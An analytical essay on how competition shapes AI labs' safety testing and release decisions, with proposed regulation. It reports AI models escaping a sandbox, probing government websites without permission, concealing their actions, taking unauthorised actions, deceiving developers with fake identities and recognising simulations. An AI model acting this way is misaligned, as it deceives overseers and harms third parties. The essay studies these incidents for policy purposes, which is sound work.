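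The episode is still good evidence that a rival's launch can change a company's priorities within days. It is weak evidence about safety testing, because nobody has published how long the testers had or what they left undone.

### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

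Anthropic's framework had contained a provision similar to OpenAI's since October 2024, and Google DeepMind wrote in its framework in 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that refusing to give instructions for a dangerous virus protects fewer people if anyone can already get them from a rival's model. But a second source still makes the instructions easier to find, and each firm can truthfully say that its own contribution to the total risk is small. If one of five firms with strict safeguards dropped them, the other four could each weaken theirs to just above the lowest level, and the least careful firm would in effect set the standard for the industry.

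Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised a framework that had committed it to hold back if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Under the revision, the company would no longer hold back alone just because it didn't yet know how to make a new model safe (Goldman, 2026, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that such commitments made little sense for one company while its competitors raced ahead. This is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety policy, because the company gave competition as a reason.

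A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defends Anthropic's position with rough numbers. If a company thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well when it leads and a 60 percent chance when someone else does, stopping alone doubles the risk of a bad outcome from 20 to 40 percent. This reasoning holds if the company is right about itself. But two rivals can each believe that they are the safer one, and at least one must be wrong. Neither will stop, and they can't use the argument to find out which of them is mistaken.

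Anthropic changed its promise, which is different from breaking it. Nobody outside the company knows of a model that the old policy would have blocked and the new one allowed. Nine months after the change, Anthropic delayed its next model, though no policy required it to.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

In July, 1,386 staff at the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. They said each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Over the next four months, OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back despite this pressure.

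| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Cancelled |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
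| November 2026 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve |

OpenAI paused training in August and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Its September pause was the second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. By then, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

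These pauses led to changes. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

But neither pause took a product off the market. OpenAI launched two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the same week it stopped training in September. The incidents also gave it reasons to stop that had little to do with public safety, because escaped agents that hack other organisations expose a company to lawsuits and government action. A firm with no competitors would have had the same reasons to fix the problem.

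### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it expected to be much better at working without human help. During internal testing, OpenAI's researchers raised concerns about two kinds of behaviour (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). The model tried to hide what it had or hadn't done during a task. It also used outside tools and took actions beyond its assignment without asking permission.

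Each fault makes the other more dangerous. If an agent asked to tidy a company's files deletes some it was never meant to touch and reports this honestly, the owner can restore them. If the agent says it deleted nothing, the owner may not find out until the backups are gone.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is a large part of what customers pay for in an agent, so OpenAI was giving up a better product, at least for a while, because of how the model behaved.

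OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, the day before its annual conference for software developers, where it could have announced the model. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. News of the cancellation could also easily have hurt OpenAI with investors, who had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Jackson nonetheless expected critics to call it a publicity stunt, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive.

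Of all these cases, this is the best evidence that a safety test can stop a release that a company wanted to make. The evidence is limited, though, because OpenAI was already selling a new model, GPT-6 Astra, which had problems of its own. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations Astra attacked software projects without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

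OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company said the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. The standard for release may therefore have been roughly that a new model be no worse than the last one. Such a standard keeps safety from declining between models, but it doesn't establish that the earlier model was safe.

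Outside scientists could say little about how dangerous the cancelled model was, though several welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope, and Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the published information didn't indicate how likely the model was to cause harm. Baronchelli also found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

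### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei wrote that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection against theft of the model's parameters. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to Nolan, Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI capabilities research.

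A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and need the next six weeks for post-training anyway. In that case, it would be presenting its normal schedule as restraint. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a trick like that. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders, to work such as alignment and security. This is better evidence that the company gave something up, because those people can no longer build its next models.

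Anthropic also faced public criticism. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. A former employee who had resigned over safety spoke at the protest, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months. Anthropic may have acted "proactively", as Amodei says, and also wanted to win these critics back.

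Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says rivals then become much more interested in the practice. If so, a delay that loses sales could partly make up for the loss by attracting researchers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

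### How much holding back cost

OpenAI's training pauses probably cost it little in sales. Its revenue grew by almost 50 percent in the quarter when both pauses took place, and most of that growth came from models it had already finished.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost more. OpenAI earns about $770 million a week. If the model would have raised sales by 5 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out five weeks after the model's planned release, the company lost about $190 million, or 2 percent of a quarter's revenue. The 5 percent and the five weeks are assumptions, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the real figures. Losing a few large customers for good could have cost it more.

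Anthropic has probably lost few sales to its delay so far, but Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reached a very different figure. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of its length, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is so small because Anthropic is delaying only one training run, and its staff can continue their research and improve their methods in the meantime. The later run should therefore produce a better model than the earlier one would have.

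Both figures can be right, because a customer waiting for a particular model may wait the full six weeks even if Anthropic's research falls behind by only three days. The estimate also doesn't count other benefits of the delay, such as six more weeks of security work, which could stop a thief from copying the model regardless of when dangerous capabilities arrive.

The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The delays are modest because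 researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic has so far promised only a trial of the wait.

### The argument that slowing down is good business

In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that the calls to slow down are sincere but argues that slowing down would also solve several business problems that rapid model improvement creates for the leading developers. One possible example is the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Thompson had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to profit from supplying this software with their models, but Microsoft has since built its own version, which can switch between different companies' models. A slower pace would give developers time to build products that are harder to replace.

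Slower development could also save companies money. They have to pay for repeated research cycles while buying enough computing to serve more customers. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, writes that a coordinated slowdown could ease this pressure, but that public evidence doesn't establish cost as the motive for the calls. Albergotti (2026) takes a stronger position in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggesting that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

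OpenAI's situation in September 2026 fits this argument. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting Altman discussed a joint safety pause with rivals, while the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that short of computing power can't sell much more even with a better model. It could use chips taken off training to serve paying customers, but only if the chips suit that work.

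However, these savings depend mostly on everyone slowing down together. A company that slows down alone still saves on training, but it risks losing customers to rivals that carry on. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges to slow down also worried some startups that build products on their models. The financial argument therefore explains the calls for a joint slowdown better than why OpenAI cancelled a finished model or why Anthropic delayed one by itself.

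Holding back a release can also be both profitable and right. This helps safety, but it means that a company's restraint in easy conditions is a poor guide to what it would do when short of money and falling behind.

### Why these cases can't settle the cause

Outsiders see only some of the decisions. Suppose a company's testers ask for more time 20 times in a year, and managers agree 15 times. If two of the five refusals leak and the company announces only one of the delays, the public will conclude that managers usually refuse. The public could see the same two refusals and one delay at a company that refused 15 requests and agreed to five. The number of known cases is therefore very weak evidence of how often competitive pressure leads managers to refuse more testing.

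The people who describe these decisions also have something at stake. Employees who talk to journalists have often lost an argument at work. Companies choose which delays to announce and how to explain them. Rivals aren't neutral either. Goldman reports that in a memo to staff that leaked in early 2026, Amodei called OpenAI's messaging about its Pentagon deal "safety theater". The 1,386 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* know the industry well, but people who feel the pressure strongly were more likely to sign.

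It is hard to isolate the effect of competition on a release, mainly because nobody can observe what the company would have done without rivals. OpenAI might have shipped the sycophantic update and released GPT-5.2 in December even as a monopoly. Comparing companies doesn't isolate the effect of competition because they also differ in size, finances and leadership. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious from outside.

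Internal records would be much better evidence. If a company logged every request for more testing time, along with the reason and the answer, an auditor could check whether managers refused more often in the weeks after a rival's launch. Even these records wouldn't be conclusive, because testers who expect a refusal may stop asking.

### The pattern that remains

Managers overrode vague warnings and acted on specific ones. OpenAI overrode testers who could say only that something felt off about the GPT-4o update, while the trial with users had produced numbers. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did measurably worse on deception and on acting without permission. OpenAI's training pauses also followed concrete incidents. Anthropic's delay is the exception, since the company says no incident prompted it. However, Anthropic had just raised a record sum from investors and could easily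 afford to wait.

Another possible explanation is that managers became more cautious about everything over time. The rushed releases date from 2025 and most of the cases of restraint from 2026, when models had become more dangerous and the companies were under much closer scrutiny.

The companies also held back in ways that protected their current income. They paused training or withheld new models but kept selling existing ones. Even when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update, it could restore the previous version within days. None of these cases shows what a company would do if the dangerous model were its main source of income.

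If specific evidence persuades managers to delay a release, short testing periods reduce the chance of a delay as well as the amount of testing. Testers who have a week can often report only a suspicion, and they may need another month to turn it into a measurement.

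## Whether common rules can protect testing time

A company that tests a model for three extra weeks while its rivals keep releasing can lose customers to them. If every company has to test for three extra weeks, customers gain less by switching, and each company's losses come mainly from the delay itself.

Suppose two firms each choose between one week of external testing and four. The three extra weeks cost a firm $0.2 billion in delayed sales, in line with the earlier estimate of about $70 million a week. One firm's extra testing also saves each firm an average of $0.2 billion, because an accident at either one would damage trust in both. If one firm tests for four weeks and the other for one, customers worth $1 billion move to the faster firm. The table shows the results in billions of dollars, with Firm A's first, relative to both firms testing for one week with no penalties.

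| Weeks of testing | No penalty | $1.5 billion penalty for testing less than four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Both take four | +0.2, +0.2 | +0.2, +0.2 |
| A takes four, B takes one | −1.0, +1.2 | −1.0, −0.3 |
| A takes one, B takes four | +1.2, −1.0 | −0.3, −1.0 |
| Both take one | 0, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |

Without a penalty, A does better by testing for one week whatever B does. It gets $1.2 billion instead of $0.2 billion if B tests for four weeks, and zero instead of a $1 billion loss if B tests for one. The same is true for B, so both test for one week and each misses out on the $0.2 billion it would get if both tested for four. With the penalty, each does better by testing for four weeks whatever the other does. The penalty has to be more than $1 billion, because the customers at stake are worth that much. If a regulator catches only half of all violations, the fine has to be more than $2 billion.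 If nobody can break the minimum, both test for four weeks.

The firms gain from the rule in this example, but that depends on how much accidents cost them. If each firm's extra testing saved the two firms only $0.05 billion apiece, each would lose $0.1 billion by testing for four weeks. They would then have reason to oppose the rule, even if it saved the public far more.

### Europe's 20 business days

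The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the closest thing to a common minimum for testing time. It treats at least 20 business days as adequate for most external evaluations. Its safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories, and xAI for the safety chapter alone. Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code restricted innovation, according to Euronews (2025), and TechInformed noted that no company based in China was among the first to sign. Developers that sell in Europe without signing must still comply with the EU's AI Act and demonstrate their compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice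 confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Signatories must have independent external evaluators assess their models. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, summarises two exceptions: a developer can skip the evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts, or if the model is as safe as one that has already met the standard.

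The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) counts a new model as similarly safe to an older one if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous. Most small updates could pass this test, while a much more capable model should fail it. But the older model can be any model that was on sale before the Code came out, if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. It could therefore be a model that evaluators had only days to test.

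The Code is less precise about what evaluators can do in their four weeks. They should have "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues say could mean any of three standards. They propose a level of access for each:

| Standard in the Code | What evaluators would get | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | They send the model requests and read its replies, with little technical information | A minor update |
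| State of the art | They also see some of the model's internal calculations and get substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
| More innovative | They can examine the model fully and fine-tune it, with comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The Commission isn't bound by these proposed levels. The lowest standard is also partly circular, because the Code defines best practice as what developers of such models accept as best. If they all give evaluators only shallow access, that can count as best practice.

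Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI didn't immediately lengthen testing. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 about two months after it signed, and external evaluators had a week or less with the model, though METR had four weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5. The European Commission couldn't yet enforce the rules.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has let the Commission evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in Europe and fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Missing the 20 days doesn't in itself break the Act, but it would weaken a developer's claim that it had followed the Code.

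The limit on fines depends on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind the current revenue of a fast-growing company. Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, so the largest possible fine in 2026 is under $140 million, about the cost of a two-week delay at $70 million a week. Its growth rates imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the maximum fine will pass $1 billion in 2027. The power to keep a model off the European market is probably a stronger deterrent for a company whose newest models bring in most of its sales.

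### The White House accord and state law

The United States has no comparable federal minimum. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company sets up controls to monitor its models during training and use. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor checks them again. An independent board committee hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. The committee could matter most when managers ignore their own staff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York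 Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord allows for later laws, and Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start".

In early December, the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

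| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety-monitoring team of its own staff | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Put basic internal standards for those controls into effect | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance | End of January 2027 |

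Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The commitments also do not require a company to wait for an auditor before releasing a model. A company could therefore keep every promise in the table and give its testers only three days. The auditor might criticise the short test afterwards, but that would help only if the board or the public acted on the criticism.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far external evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum testing period, and its largest fine is $1 million per violation, less than the cost of a few hours' delay in the example above. But the disclosures can still make a rushed test visible to customers and journalists. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes New York's measure as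 similar and notes that states kept passing such rules after Trump signed an order meant to curtail them.

Some proposed federal rules would go further but still wouldn't guarantee enough time for testing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a framework under which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A rule like this limits how long testing can delay a launch but sets no minimum testing time. It also gives a developer little reason to help an understaffed agency finish on time.

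### Amodei's proposals and their critics

Amodei has called for stronger rules several times in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he wanted compulsory testing like that for cars, aircraft and drugs, with government power to block or reverse unsafe releases. His September essay proposed common safety standards among companies in democratic countries. He argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work without their losing their commercial advantage, the same reasoning as in the two-firm example.

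In November Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. According to Parekh's summary, companies would assess models they use internally as well as those they sell. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security dangers, and the government could block a release or even a training run. To pace development, an agency would hold back models that reach set levels of ability without matching safeguards. Amodei now prefers this to limiting the computing a company can use for research, because holding back unsafe models rewards a company for making its models safer.

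A rule that blocks a model's release until its safeguards are good enough could protect testing better than a fixed number of days. The proposed speed limit on research would also create a waiting period, which Amodei suggests the law set at 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to improve the next one, according to Parekh, compared with the 14 days that Anthropic is trying voluntarily. Evaluators could use that time to test the new model, but the limit wouldn't by itself stop the company from selling the model.

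OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes. Companies would raise these limits only as safeguards were shown to work. Parekh notes that the essay included no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. Under such an agreement, each firm in the two-firm example still has the same reason to break it.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. One reason for suspicion is that Anthropic would gain from parts of the plan. Karpf argues that Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, which would burden its rivals more. Karpf also thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well.

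Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because they have legal authority to be there, backed by heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would work beside people with the same skills who earn perhaps five times as much, and might soon apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

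The criticism of voluntary monitoring is strong, but it applies less to Amodei's full proposal. In September he asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and his November plan would let an agency overrule Anthropic as well as its competitors. A rule that benefits the company proposing it can still be a good rule. The concern about pay remains no matter who orders the evaluation, unless the agency can afford to compete for staff.

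Jackson makes a related objection about release decisions. He thought OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but he didn't think any private company should decide whether such a model is safe enough for the public. Rivals could take advantage of the delay, and those that were behind had an especially strong incentive to ignore safety concerns. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide. They would need enough expert staff, and could be too cautious or treat a company differently for political reasons. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process to prevent such political decisions, so that a government can't block a model secretly or on a whim.

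### What could go wrong with a minimum

A developer can meet a 20-day minimum with weak tests. An evaluator may learn less from four weeks of putting standard questions to a model with its safeguards on than from one week with a version that has none. Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards can hide what a model can do, and that limits on the number of requests can leave too few results for reliable statistics. The Code also includes quality standards, which cover sample sizes, repeated tests under different conditions and results that others can reproduce. But a regulator can count days far more easily than it can judge the quality of a test, so companies are more likely to meet the time requirement than the quality standards.

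The model may also change during testing. Suppose evaluators find a dangerous flaw on day 15 and the developer fixes it by retraining the model. If the 20-day period restarts, the total rises to 35 days, and the developer has a reason to leave smaller flaws unfixed. If the period doesn't restart, customers get a version that evaluators have had for only five days. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the tests that the change could affect and restart the whole period only after a major change. Someone other than the developer would have to decide which changes are major.

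Small firms would pay proportionally more for an external evaluation. Staff have to arrange secure access, answer questions and negotiate contracts, and much of this work is the same for a firm of any size. If an evaluation cost $2 million, that would be 0.02 percent of Anthropic's estimated costs for 2025 and 0.6 percent of what MiniMax spent in nine months. Charnock and colleagues suggest that standard procedures and a single contact person would reduce the work. The Code's safety chapter also exempts most small developers, because it covers only the most advanced models.

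There may not be enough evaluators, either. If five developers each released six major models a year, and a separate team spent 20 business days testing each model for each of the four main dangers in the Code, the work would take 2,400 team-days. That is about ten teams working full-time, not counting the time to design new tests. Evaluators need rare skills and developers are trying to hire them too, so ten teams may be hard to staff even though the industry seems rich enough to afford them.

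A rule in one place doesn't bind developers elsewhere. A company can launch in the United States while it completes its tests for Europe, and lose only a few weeks of European sales. Chinese developers can release models that anyone can download, whatever American law requires. The commercial pressure from Chinese competition may be smaller, because China's leading AI firms earn much less than OpenAI and Anthropic do, so fewer customers might leave for them. If those customers were worth $0.1 billion instead of $1 billion, a penalty of just over $0.1 billion would be enough in the two-firm example. The danger from an untested foreign model would remain, and reducing it requires agreement between governments. Amodei supports such talks and has welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

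Competition law is an obstacle to companies that want to agree on a minimum without waiting for governments. Rivals that jointly delay their products can harm customers even if their motive is safety, and the delay could also help them keep prices up. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and they would probably face less legal risk discussing test methods than release dates. A legislature can avoid much of the problem by setting the testing period itself, because each company would then be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its competitors.
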